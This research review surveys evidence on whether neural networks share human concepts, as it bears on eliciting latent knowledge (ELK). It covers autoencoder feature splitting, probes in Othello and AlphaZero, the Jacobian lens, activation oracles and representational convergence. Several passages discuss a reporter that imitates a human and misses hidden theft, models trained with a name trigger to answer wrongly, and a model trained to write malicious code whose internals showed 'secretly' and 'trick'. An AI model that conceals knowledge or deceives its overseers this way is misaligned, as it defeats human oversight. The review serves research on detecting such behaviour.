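The greatest error is 0.25 with six entries, 0.067 with 12 and 0.017 with 24. Each increase in the dictionary's size reduces the error, so the entries keep splitting and no number of entries is the right one. Two training runs might also centre their entries on different hours. A translator could instead read the exact time from two coordinates, without a dictionary. The character count that Claude 3.5 Haiku represents along a curve is a similar case in a real model.

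### A case for basic units

Other researchers think that basic units exist and that autoencoders can find them. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) assume that a network's activations are sums of features from a large fixed set, with at most K of them active on any input. They prove that if every combination of K features occurs, with enough variety in their strengths, no other dictionary can reproduce the activations exactly with fewer than K active entries. A dictionary with fewer entries in total would need at least 2K active entries on some inputs.

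The condition about combinations excludes hierarchies, since a square never appears without a shape. For hierarchies, they prove a weaker result: a large enough dictionary should have entries that are active when the broad feature is present and others that are active when each narrow feature is present. The proof works only if the strengths of the broad and narrow features vary in many combinations. In the shape example, both strengths are always 1, so a single entry can represent both features. If some pictures were strongly shapes but only weakly squares, an entry with a fixed mixture of the two couldn't reconstruct every picture.

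The theory predicts that a broad feature lost to splitting will return in an even larger dictionary. Peng and colleagues found examples in dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 entries. In one, the best entry for words starting with "a" became less accurate as the dictionaries grew, then improved at the largest sizes. This drop in accuracy disappeared when the researchers allowed the smaller dictionaries as many active entries as the largest ones, which suggests that much of the splitting comes from allowing too few entries to be active at once.

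They also found that about 70 per cent of the directions in dictionaries of 4,096 entries had a close match in every larger dictionary. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared 26 to 59 per cent of their directions. With an older method, which picks the directions along which the activations vary most, the overlap was never more than 15 per cent.

These results are compatible with the 30 per cent that Paulo and Belrose found, because Peng and colleagues asked how many entries of a small dictionary survive in larger ones, while Paulo and Belrose compared two very large dictionaries and used a stricter test. Both results make sense if common features recur and rare ones often don't, and Peng and colleagues did find that common features were more likely to persist. That would be of limited help with ELK, because a kind of theft nobody has seen before would probably involve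 rare features. Peng and colleagues also tested only embedding models, which turn a whole text into a list of numbers so that computers can compare texts. The results might be different for a predictor that has to track a changing situation.

A feature that recurs may still be hard to understand. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, examined hundreds of autoencoders and ranked entries by their average share of the total strength on an input. The highest-ranked entries were harder to interpret than the rest and more likely to duplicate one another. Studies that weight every entry equally can miss this, because a few entries supply a disproportionate share of the total strength. In the median dictionary, the ten most frequently active entries supplied 7.8 per cent of it, although the dictionaries had thousands of entries.

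### Whether the network or the tool lacks units

Chanin and colleagues also trained an autoencoder with four entries on artificial activations that they had built from four known features. It recovered all four when the features occurred independently. When one feature could occur only together with another, the autoencoder mixed the two, as in the shape example. Because an autoencoder can fail to recover units that exist, a dictionary without clean units is weak evidence that the network has none.

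Disagreement between training runs is also weak evidence that a network lacks basic units. The network is the same in every run, so the differences must come from the autoencoders, whose loss has many solutions that no small adjustment can improve. A tidier dictionary wouldn't prove that the network has basic units, because an autoencoder that must learn broad entries first will probably produce some even if the network never uses them. To find out whether the network uses them, researchers have to intervene on it, as Chanin and colleagues did with "short".

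Whether a network has basic units may also depend on the feature. "Starts with S" looks like a single direction that the dictionary split up. The time of day in the example has no smallest part, so in that case the network itself lacks a basic unit.

### Translating without basic units

A translator doesn't need a unit for each concept. In the shape example, measuring the activations along the shape direction gives 1 for squares, triangles and irregular shapes, whatever entries an autoencoder has learned. Similarly, Chanin and colleagues found that simple linear probes identified first letters better than the best single entries of any autoencoder they tested on the same activations.

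A combination of entries can also represent a concept. One dictionary had separate entries for a capital L and a small l at the start of a word, and using both identified words starting with L much better than using either alone. "Starts with L" had no entry of its own, but it could easily be translated as "at least one of these two entries is active."

Longer combinations take more bits to describe. Naming one entry in a dictionary of 131,072 takes 17 bits, so listing the 1,000 entries that a concept covers takes about 17,000 bits. If further splitting raised the number to 100,000, the list would take 1.7 million bits. But a probe that gives a 16-bit weight to each of 4,096 activations takes about 65,000 bits, however finely the dictionary is split. So a long list of entries doesn't show that the shortest translation is long. Showing that a concept has no translation would require showing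 that no usable function of the activations tracks it, which the splitting experiments don't test.

Absorption creates a more serious problem, because it can make a translation look right when it isn't. Suppose the vault's reporter answers "gone" whenever a general entry for "diamond missing" is active, and "safe" otherwise. This works in every training scene, where thieves carry the diamond away. Then a plan uses a rare trick that has its own entry, which has absorbed the general one. The general entry stays inactive, so the reporter answers "safe". A reporter that checked both entries would have answered correctly, but its answers would match the first reporter's in every training scene.

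A probe would avoid this mistake if the predictor represented the missing diamond along the same direction in both kinds of theft, as Gemma did for the first letter of "short". Chanin and colleagues could confirm their result by checking how "short" is spelled. The vault's owner has no comparable way to check the rare theft, but she could remove the shared direction from the narrow entry and repeat the test with the shop footage.

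## Evidence that trained networks represent human concepts

Even if a dictionary has no entry for a familiar concept, a translator may be able to read the concept from the activations in another way. Researchers have looked for such concepts in networks that play board games, in language models, and across networks of different designs. Their evidence varies in strength:

| Finding | What it supports | What it leaves open |
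|---|---|---|
| A probe can *decode* a property from the activations | A short, fast translation exists for inputs like those tested | The probe may track something that only goes along with the property |
| *Altering* the representation changes behaviour as expected | The activations that the translator reads help cause the output | The network may work differently in unusual situations |
| The network *relies* on the representation in new situations | A translation that people have checked on familiar cases may hold in unfamiliar ones | Other concepts may not behave this way |

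The vault's owner needs evidence of reliance, because the plans that worry her are unfamiliar ones.

### Board positions in Othello networks

In the board game Othello, players place discs to trap their opponent's discs, which then change colour. A disc's colour therefore depends on many earlier moves. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model on 20 million random games, each written as a list of squares. The model was given neither the board nor the rules, but its top predicted move was illegal only 0.01 per cent of the time. Memorization alone doesn't explain this accuracy, because a version trained without games that began with one of the four possible opening moves had an error rate of only 0.02 per cent.

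A non-linear probe classified each square as black, white or empty with an error rate of 1.7 per cent in the best layer, compared with about 26 per cent on an untrained network. The team then altered the activations until the probe's output changed the colour of one disc, and compared the model's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions averaged 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 when the activations were left alone. On boards that no legal game can reach, the errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. Those boards can't have appeared in training, so this is evidence that the model also relies on its representation of the board to predict moves.

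Linear probes had error rates of at least 20 per cent, and Li and colleagues concluded that the representation was essentially non-linear. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found that the model does represent the board linearly, but with each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than as black or white. Linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" were up to 99.6 per cent accurate, compared with about 75 per cent for "black", "white" and "empty". Adding a single direction to the activations changed a disc's owner as reliably as the earlier method had.

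This is a small ontology mismatch. Suppose an activation is 1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours". A value of 1 means a black disc when Black is about to move and a white disc one turn later, so no fixed multiple of the activation gives the colour. Reading the sign, and reversing it if White is about to move, gives the colour. This translation is only slightly longer than a linear one, but researchers who tried only linear probes for the human concept of disc colour would have missed it.

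The model uses more than its representation of the board. From about halfway through a game, it often works out the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where probes can read the whole board correctly. Nanda and colleagues suggest that simpler rules may be enough when few squares are empty. Altering the board representation still changed the predictions in these positions, so the model seems to use both methods. A reporter that read only this representation could answer questions about the discs correctly and still miss part of the reason for a prediction.

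*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) retrained seven kinds of language model, including Mistral and Qwen2.5, on Othello and found further evidence that they represent the board internally. The result therefore doesn't depend on one small network, but it may depend on the game. The legal moves follow from the board, so tracking the board is very useful for predicting them. Researchers also knew from the rules which variables to look for, whereas they have no such list for the real world.

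### Chess concepts without human games

Language models learn from human text, so it is unsurprising if they represent human concepts. AlphaZero, a system from the AI company DeepMind, learned chess only by playing against itself. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, tested its network for concepts that people use, such as threats and king safety. They took many of these from the code of Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program, and trained a linear probe for each on up to 100,000 positions. For concepts with a numerical value, they measured accuracy by

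r² = 1 − (squared error of the probe) / (squared error of always guessing the average)

A probe's r² is 1 if its predictions are perfect and 0 if it always guesses the average. For Stockfish's overall assessment of a position, r² was very low early in training but later rose above 0.75 by the tenth of the network's 20 blocks of layers.

In all 12 positions where the probe most overestimated Stockfish's score for White, White could take Black's queen. Stockfish's formula can leave out such captures because a separate search handles them, while AlphaZero's network seems to account for them. The concept the probe found was therefore close to Stockfish's assessment but not identical.

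These results show only that the concepts can be decoded from the network. McGrath and colleagues say that their probes measure correlation, not causation, and that the network might contain a different concept that varies with the human one. The probes also failed on some concepts, especially those about pawns. For threats, accuracy peaked in an early layer and then fell sharply, so a reporter that read only the last layer would miss them.

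The study answers the objection about human text, but AlphaZero's input still has a separate channel for each type of piece, so it starts with the human way of dividing up a chessboard. A predictor that starts from camera pixels doesn't have this advantage. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) later looked for chess concepts in AlphaZero that people lacked and tried to teach them to four grandmasters.

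### Models trained to answer wrongly

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, designed a test much closer to ELK. They trained language models to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to make systematic mistakes when the name was "Bob". In the addition task, for example, Bob accepts sums whose first digit is one too high, such as 31 + 14 = 55. They did this with eight base models and 12 sets of questions, producing 96 "quirky" models.

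Linear probes were trained on Alice's easiest questions and tested on Bob's hardest. In Alice's prompts, the correct answer and the model's output are the same, so a probe could learn to track either one. The same ambiguity exists between the direct translator and the human simulator.

Each probe's score is the probability that it ranks a random true statement above a random false one, so guessing scores 0.5. On hard questions, a probe that had learned Bob's answers scored 0.53, and one trained on correct answers in Alice's prompts scored 0.87. The best method for transferring from Alice's easy questions to Bob's hard ones scored 0.79, about 75 per cent of the way from the lower score to the higher. Without the change in difficulty, it covered 89 per cent of the gap.

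Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks, because a model has to work out the correct sum to apply Bob's addition rule, so we would expect to find the correct sum inside it. Judging whether one sentence implies or contradicts another is a better test. Bob's answers there depend only on whether the second sentence contains a word like "not", so the model can predict them without understanding either sentence. The best method still covered 86 per cent of the gap, so the model had apparently kept representing the right answer when it no longer needed it.

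In later layers, the probes also sometimes followed the model's output instead of the truth. When Mallen and colleagues varied the wording of the prompts for one model, Mistral 7B, the average share of the gap that the probes closed fell from 63 to 41 per cent. Bob's mistakes also follow simple rules, whereas a human simulator would make all the mistakes a careful observer would.

The team had more success detecting that something was wrong. They recorded the probes' outputs on Alice's easy questions, then flagged outputs that looked unusual by comparison. With the best probes, this method distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with a score of 0.95 on the same scale, though it was built without any examples of Bob.

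Later studies have had mixed results. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, trained a model to give hints about a secret word without saying it. They recovered the word from the model's internals, but methods that used only its outputs also worked, so this test doesn't show that looking inside is necessary. In the 2026 tests by Canavan and colleagues, no method was reliable on all the harder material. Those tests are a better guide to what happens when the questions change more.

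### Concepts that a model is ready to put into words

Recent studies have found familiar concepts in much larger models. In 2025, Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* traced multilingual circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku (recounted in *J-Space*, 2026). If a model uses one representation of a concept for several languages, someone translating the model's concepts into human ones has to translate it only once, and a probe trained on English is more likely to work on French. But people wrote the text in every language, so the shared concept might come from how people describe the world.

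In July 2026, researchers at Anthropic described a way to find representations that a model could put into words, even if it isn't about to. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, call it the *Jacobian lens*. For each layer, they compute a matrix

J = average of ∂(final state) / ∂(state at this layer)

The final state is the set of activations from which the model computes its next word. The average covers 1,000 prompts and all later positions in the text, so J estimates how a small change at this layer would usually affect what the model writes later. Multiplying the current activations by J, then applying the model's last step, gives a score for every word or word fragment in its vocabulary. The highest-scoring ones are those the activations would tend to make the model say.

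In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was asked to copy a sentence about a painting while silently computing 3² − 2. The lens returned "nine" in the middle layers and "seven" in later ones, although the model wrote neither. In another test, the model was asked to think of a sport and then name it. The lens showed "Soccer", and when the team swapped the direction for "Soccer" with the one for "Rugby", the model answered "Rugby".

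They then tested how much of a concept's representation matters for such reports by splitting the representation into a part that a few lens directions can express and a remainder. The first part accounted for only 6 to 7 per cent of the variance, but swapping it put the new concept among the model's top five answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent when they swapped the remainder. So a concept can be easy to read and alter even if most of its representation is unexplained.

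The lens accounts for at most 10 per cent of the variance in the activations, and the rest still affects what the model does. When the model had to continue a passage written in the past tense, it chose words in the right tense, but "past" never appeared in the lens. The word did appear when the model was asked when the events took place. In the first task, then, the model was using the tense in a form that the lens didn't pick up. A predictor might use the fact of a theft in the same way, so a reporter built on the lens could miss it.

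The lens also finds human words by design, because every entry in its list comes from the model's vocabulary, so it can't show that the model has no other concepts. The basic version also misses familiar concepts that take more than one vocabulary item to write. Since the lens selects directions for their effect on the model's output, it isn't surprising that changing them changes the model's answers. It is more informative that, with these directions suppressed, the model still wrote fluently but struggled with complex reasoning.

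Gurnee and colleagues compare these representations to the contents of consciousness. Dehaene and Naccache (2026) examine that comparison from the perspective of neuroscience in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* ELK doesn't depend on the comparison. The lens sometimes showed what a model was concealing, which matters more for ELK. For example, it returned "secretly" and "trick" in a model trained to write malicious code.

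### Models trained to describe activations

The closest existing thing to ARC's reporter is an *activation oracle*, a language model trained to answer questions in ordinary language about another model's activations. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes oracles for four models, including Llama 3.3 70B and Claude Haiku 3.5. The oracles were trained on about a million examples. Training the one for Llama took the equivalent of 90 hours on a single H200 chip, so training compute isn't the obstacle here.

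An oracle is usually a modified copy of the model it reads. Research cited in *Split Personality Training* (2026) offers some support for this choice, since models explained their own computations better than other models could.

The training questions are a more serious concern. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) describes the training mix for an oracle that reads the model Qwen3.6-27B. In about 38 per cent of the examples the oracle answers a question about the user, in another 38 per cent it produces the surrounding text, and in most of the rest it predicts what the model will say. An oracle could do well on these tasks by reconstructing the text and answering as an intelligent reader would, which is close to what the human simulator does. Nothing in this mix would penalize an oracle for missing a fact that the model had worked out but no reader would notice.

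Researchers can check an oracle by training a secret or a habit into a model and asking the oracle about it. They know what they changed, so they can grade the oracle's answers, but they can plant only things they have thought of. *Activation Oracles* tests whether an oracle trained only on the original model can also read modified versions of it.

An oracle's answers are harder to check when the correct answer isn't known. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites a study of safety tasks in which about half of the oracles' free-text answers were too general to check. The paper also describes a method that asks the same question several times and keeps only answers that recur often enough. This reduces invented answers but wouldn't expose a human simulator, which could give the same wrong answer every time. The oracle's stated confidence is almost unrelated to whether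 its answer is correct.

A "no" from an oracle is also weak evidence that a concept is absent. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) studies oracles that have developed blind spots for particular concepts, and distinguishes whether a concept is present in the activations from whether the oracle can put it into words. A separate probe could help researchers tell whether the concept is absent or the oracle failed to report it. They could check a "yes" by altering the representation and seeing whether the model's behaviour changes to match.

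### Whether different networks converge

If networks with different designs arrive at the same representation, the structure of the world might be the reason, and human concepts might then fit that representation too. In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed the *Platonic representation hypothesis*, which holds that more capable models converge on a shared statistical representation of the world, even if they learn from different kinds of data. According to *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025), Huh and colleagues tested this by measuring whether different models place the same items close together.

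*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger et al., 2026) identifies two other reasons such scores can rise. Chance similarity depends on the networks' width, and researchers often report the best match among all pairs of layers. Two 30-layer networks have 900 such pairs. If each pair independently had a 1 per cent chance of a high score, at least one would almost certainly get one.

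Gröger and colleagues corrected for this by shuffling the items and measuring the scores that arise by chance. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that, with this correction, scores comparing the whole arrangement of items mostly stopped rising with model size, but agreement about each item's nearest neighbours kept rising. Shi, Han and colleagues reply in *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) that correcting the best score over many layers can remove a real trend, so the whole arrangement may still converge.

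Even if networks really do converge, they might not converge on the truth. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and found that networks with random weights were more alike than trained ones. The trained models were most alike on hard problems, where their reasoning failed. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that agreement may partly reflect spurious correlations. Ten predictors trained on the same vault camera might all converge on what the camera shows rather than on what is in the vault.

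A working translation between two networks would be more direct evidence than a similarity score. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built one for embedding models, which represent each text as a vector. Their method, vec2vec, takes vectors that two models produced from different texts, with no matched pairs. It learns to translate between the two sets under several constraints. As a group, the translated vectors must resemble the other model's own. A vector translated there and back must return to where it started, and the relations between pairs of vectors must stay the same.

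To test a translation, the researchers checked whether it was closer to the other model's vector for the same text than to that model's vectors for 8,191 other texts. On new texts of the same kind as the training data, it was closer 82 to 100 per cent of the time, depending on the pair of models. Three of the five models share a design, and pairs of these were easy to match, since even untranslated vectors found the right match at least 99 per cent of the time.

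The results were much worse on medical records. For one pair of models, only 1 per cent of translations were closer to the right vector than to any other, compared with 84 per cent on the original kind of text. The average similarity between a translation and its target hardly changed, at 0.82 instead of 0.83, so anyone who couldn't check individual matches would have missed the failure. Medical records probably resemble one another so much that a translation can land near the right vector and still be closer to many wrong ones.

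Jha and colleagues conclude that a stronger version of the Platonic hypothesis holds in practice, in which people can learn the translation without matched examples. That is a reasonable reading of the results on ordinary text, but the medical records are closer to ELK, where a translation learned on familiar cases has to work on unfamiliar ones. The method also translates between the vectors of two networks, and nobody has a set of vectors for human concepts to use in place of one network's. Even with such a set, a method that relies only on structure couldn't choose between maps that preserve the structure equally well, as with the two coins in the sealed box.

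## Evidence that trained networks use concepts humans lack

Suppose researchers examine the vault's predictor and find something that doesn't match anything people would say about the room. The predictor might have a useful concept that nobody has thought of, such as a property of buildings that makes theft likely. It might have no consistent model of the room and instead predict the footage using many shortcuts, each of which works in some scenes. Or it might have a familiar concept with different boundaries, such as a category of robbers that includes locksmiths.

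The cases grouped as "alien concepts" cause different problems. A new concept may leave the old ones intact, in which case a translator can ignore it. If the predictor relies on shortcuts, it may contain no answer to translate. If it draws a concept's boundary differently from humans, the difference matters only for cases near the boundary.

### New chess concepts from AlphaZero

The best evidence of useful new concepts comes from AlphaZero, which combines a network that evaluates chess positions with a search that looks ahead. In each position, the search produces a preferred line of play and several inferior ones. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, assumed that some concept explains the preference. They looked for a direction v in one layer's activations that satisfies

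v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every step t

Here z⁺ₜ is the network's activations t moves into the preferred line, and z⁻ₜ is its activations at the same point in an inferior line. For plans that work by avoiding something, they reversed the inequality. They favoured directions with few non-zero entries and used only positions where two versions of AlphaZero, one considerably stronger than the other, selected different moves as best.

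Many of the resulting directions represented familiar ideas or applied to only one position, so the team filtered them. To check that a concept was teachable, they took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely found the right move in positions involving the concept, trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. This filter removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates. They then kept a concept only if they could reconstruct its direction better from AlphaZero's games than from human games, which removed 27.1 per cent of the rest. Fewer than 2 per cent of the original candidates passed both.

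Four grandmasters then tried to learn 13 of these concepts without being told what the concepts were. Each attempted about four puzzles per concept, studied AlphaZero's preferred lines for those puzzles, and then tried new puzzles on the same concepts.

| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
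| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

Scores rose on eight concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, and Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12. That seems too low, because results this mixed imply a standard error of at least 0.3 if each concept counts as one observation. With a standard error of 0.3, the gain would still be nearly three times the standard error.

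A bigger problem is that the grandmasters may just have learned to look for surprising moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this, though they think players this experienced already look for such moves. They controlled for a similar effect in the AI student by training it on random positions from AlphaZero's games, but had no equivalent control group of grandmasters. They call the study a proof of concept.

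One of the puzzles shows what a new concept can look like. A grandmaster wanted to move White's bishop to a natural central square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move by Black, then retreated it to that square. In one line, White later gives up the queen for a bishop and a knight, which normally loses. White comes out ahead only because the provoked pawn move has weakened Black's king. Players already knew about provoking weaknesses and sacrificing queens, but the combination was unfamiliar. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of four puzzles before studying it and two of four afterwards.

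This suggests that some of AlphaZero's new concepts aren't very alien, but it's hard to generalize because of how the concepts were selected. The team looked only for concepts that correspond to a single direction, and kept only those that a weaker version of AlphaZero could learn from examples. The discarded candidates may have been mostly noise, or may have included ideas that no person could learn.

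The finding resembles ARC's case of a predictor with higher-level variables for which people have no concepts, but in ARC's case those variables replace the familiar ones. McGrath and colleagues found that AlphaZero still represents many human chess concepts, and it also receives the position of every piece as input. A reporter could therefore report where the queen is even if it couldn't explain why AlphaZero would sacrifice it.

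An older result shows that networks can also use patterns people can't see. In 2019, Ilyas and colleagues made tiny changes to photographs so that an image classifier mistook, say, a dog for a cat. They labelled the altered photographs with the classifier's mistaken answers and trained a new network on them. The new network recognized ordinary photographs of cats far better than chance, although every "cat" in its training data looked like something else to a person. The changes must therefore have contained patterns useful for recognizing real cats. Both networks still used these *non-robust features* to choose among human categories.

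### Good predictions without Newton's laws

A network can also predict well without the concepts people use to explain the same events. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on 10 million simulated sequences of planets orbiting a sun. Its predictions for new solar systems were almost perfect, with an r² above 0.9999.

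In Newton's physics, the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of the bodies determine what happens next. Vafa and colleagues reasoned that a network that had learned this should use the same quantities to learn a related task from a few examples. They made 100 small datasets in which the correct output was a simple function of these quantities, and trained a separate copy of the network on each. The copies often gave similar outputs for orbits in very different states, and different outputs for orbits in similar states.

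They also trained the network to predict the gravitational force between a planet and its sun, which Newton's law gives as

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them, and G is a constant. A planet's mass is almost impossible to infer from its orbit, because light and heavy planets follow the same path around a much heavier sun. The team therefore included two true force values from each test system in the training data, so the network mainly had to learn how force changes with distance.

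They then used a program to search for a formula that fitted the network's predictions. It found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. The same procedure recovered Newton's law every time when they applied it to a model that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

These formulas don't show that the network discovered five laws of gravity unknown to humans, because the program returns a formula even when the predictions follow no law, and the network could predict positions without computing force. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it relied on separate shortcuts. But their method tests for a particular world model that researchers must specify, so it can't directly show what the network uses instead.

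Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, attribute the failure to how the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own random initial vector, so at first the network had no information that bins 3,000 and 3,001 were neighbours. Even after training, a linear probe for the coordinates reached an r² of only about 0.86. A network that represents positions this poorly can't compute distances reliably, so it can't compute the force.

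Liu and colleagues gave their own networks the coordinates as ordinary numbers, with some noise added during training so that small errors wouldn't build up. They then varied how many past positions each network could use:

| Past positions available | r² of probes for force | r² of probes for the shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | About 0.9 | About 0.998 |
| 2 | About 0.999 | About 0.9 |

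The network given 100 past positions apparently fits an ellipse to the orbit and continues along it, as the astronomer Johannes Kepler might have done. The network given only two, which are enough to determine the next position in Newton's physics, represents the force precisely. The first network predicted better because its method is less sensitive to noise.

This is a good objection to treating the orbit study as evidence that transformers can't learn a coherent world model. It also shows the danger of testing for only one world model. Someone who tested the first network only for force would have found an imperfect version of Newton's physics and missed an almost perfect version of Kepler's, which people also understand.

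However, the two studies tested different things. Liu and colleagues used probes, which show that a quantity can be decoded but not that the network would use it to learn a new task. Their task was also easier, because every planet orbited a sun of the same mass and the force depended only on the planet's position.

Vafa and colleagues also tested networks trained on Othello, and the results are more directly relevant to ELK. They gave each board a random label of 0 or 1, so all move sequences leading to the same board had the same label. They trained each network on 100 labelled sequences. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative, a transformer that had learned Othello scored 0.70 for giving the same label to identical boards and 0.62 for distinguishing different ones. A transformer with no previous training scored 0.71 and 0.84, respectively.

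The trained networks tended to confuse boards that allow the same legal moves. They had learned to predict legal moves, which didn't require them to distinguish those boards. But probes can read almost the whole board from similar networks, and changing that representation changes the moves they predict. So a network can represent a fact and use it for its original task without relying on it when it learns a new one. Similarly, a reporter trained on a few labelled scenes might learn to distinguish only situations that lead to different footage, even if the predictor also represents where the diamond is.

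The orbit network resembles ARC's messy mismatch, in which a predictor relies on many correlations that don't form a hierarchy. The network whose neurons each contribute to an arithmetic answer is another mild example. But neither network is an example of ARC's worst case, which requires the predictor to know the fact people are asking about. If the orbit network doesn't use force to predict positions, it doesn't know the force in ARC's sense, so a reporter that can't state the force isn't omitting anything the network knows.

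### Familiar categories and their best examples

Language models have most of the categories people use, but they may organize them differently. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 40 models with data on 1,049 items in 34 categories, taken from psychology experiments in the 1970s. In those experiments, people rated how well each item represented its category. People consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin, for example.

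For each model, the researchers grouped the items whose vectors were close together, then compared these groups with the human categories. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the models averaged about 0.55 in their best layers. Every model did significantly better than chance.

The models agreed much less with people about which items were typical of a category. Shani and colleagues measured how close each item's vector was to its category's vector, such as "robin" to "bird". For most models, the correlation between this closeness and people's typicality ratings was below 0.2. So the study mainly found differences within categories rather than at their boundaries.

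The distance between two vectors is a crude measure of typicality. A model might represent how typical a robin is in some other way, and might answer correctly when asked. Shani and colleagues also couldn't test the leading closed models, because their method requires access to the models' internal vectors.

They also claim that models compress information more efficiently than people, who keep more of the nuance. They scored each grouping by adding the number of bits needed to describe it to the average squared distance between each item and the centre of its group. The models' groupings scored better than the human categories. But the researchers measured these distances in the models' own vectors, and created the models' groupings with a method designed to make the distances small. This put the human categories at a disadvantage, so the result is weak evidence that people and models have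 different goals.

For ELK, these differences are the least serious problem in this section. ARC asks only about central examples of a concept, so it doesn't matter whether the predictor treats a penguin as a typical bird. The differences would matter if a central example for people were a borderline case for the predictor. A reporter might then recognize a polished diamond but not an uncut one. Developers could usually find such mistakes by testing the reporter on examples that people can identify, but ARC is worried about failures on examples that people can't.

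### Whether more capable networks are harder to understand

Translation might become harder once networks surpass human ability. Evan Hubinger describes this conjecture in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019), a post about the views of Olah, who studies the insides of neural networks. On this view, very simple models are easy to understand, and somewhat stronger ones are harder because their concepts are confused. Models become easier to understand again as they approach human ability and learn the clear concepts that people use. Beyond that level, their concepts become increasingly alien. Hubinger warns that this is his interpretation and may not be exactly what Olah believes.

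Testing the whole curve would require measuring how understandable many networks are, including some well above human ability. The studies in this section cover only parts of it. Shani and colleagues found that BERT-large, which has 340 million parameters, matched human categories as well as or better than models 100 times larger. They also tracked one language model, OLMo-7B, through training and found that its match with human categories improved quickly during roughly the first fifth of training, then slowly. This gives some support to the idea that networks acquire human categories as they learn, but it doesn't show that larger models are easier to understand.

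AlphaZero provides some evidence, at least in chess, that a system can play better than any person, use concepts that people lack, and still represent many familiar concepts in a readable form. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, the 2023 preprint of the grandmaster study, also reports a search for directions that represent familiar concepts. In one of the network's later layers, the directions for types of chess piece passed 99 per cent of the tests on new positions, those for a set of strategic themes passed 92 per cent, and those for concepts from Stockfish passed 76 per cent.

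A single curve can't separate how much of a network people can explain from whether they can still find a particular concept in it. Explaining the network might get harder while finding the concept stays easy. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) depends mainly on finding the concept. Evidence from AlphaZero can't settle what would happen in other systems, because AlphaZero's input already specifies each piece's type.

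### New words for machine concepts

If a network has a useful concept that people lack, people could name it. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, propose that people and AI systems develop new words for the concepts they don't share. They taught language models one new word that controls the length of an answer and another that makes answers more varied. People already understand both ideas, so this shows how to teach a human concept to a machine, which is easier than teaching a machine's concept to people.

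The grandmasters did some of this by studying examples, without new words. Schut and colleagues point out that describing a new concept in existing words will always make it sound like an old one, so it may need its own term. A name alone wouldn't have helped the grandmasters choose better moves, but it could help people discuss a concept once they had learned it from examples.

New words could help the vault's owner ask about things she had never thought of. Suppose the predictor has a concept that groups many ways of deceiving a camera, most of them unknown to people. Researchers could call it "glimming" and show her examples until she could recognize it. She could then ask whether a plan involves glimming.

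The owner would need to know that she had understood "glimming" correctly. Chess players can test their understanding of a concept by playing out a position and seeing who wins. The owner could test hers on known tricks, but not on a trick that deceives every camera and everyone who checks. If "glimming" meant "deceiving the camera in a way that people eventually notice", every example she could check would still fit her understanding of it. A reporter could then truthfully say there was no glimming while a thief took the diamond using a trick nobody would ever notice.

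## Conditions under which two world models must share concepts

The vault's owner can't check her understanding of "glimming" on the cases that matter most, so she would need some other reason, such as a mathematical guarantee, to think that she and the predictor share the concept. John Wentworth and other alignment researchers have looked for conditions under which any two good models of the same world must share certain concepts.

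Their work starts from the *natural abstraction hypothesis*. As Wentworth states it, the hypothesis combines several claims, each of which could fail even if the others held:

- The world has small summaries that contain whatever is relevant far away. A thermometer outside the vault responds to the temperature of the air inside, and hardly at all to where each molecule is.
- Many kinds of learner arrive at roughly the same summaries.
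- Most human concepts are summaries of this kind.

Wentworth argues that something like the first claim must often be true, or science wouldn't work the way it does. The others are harder to support. The evidence that different networks converge is mixed, and what they share may come from their training data. Wentworth and Lorell (*Natural Latents*, 2025) add that babies can learn a word from a handful of examples, so they must have few candidates for its meaning before they hear it. This is good evidence that people share concepts with one another, but babies also share a kind of brain that an AI system doesn't have.

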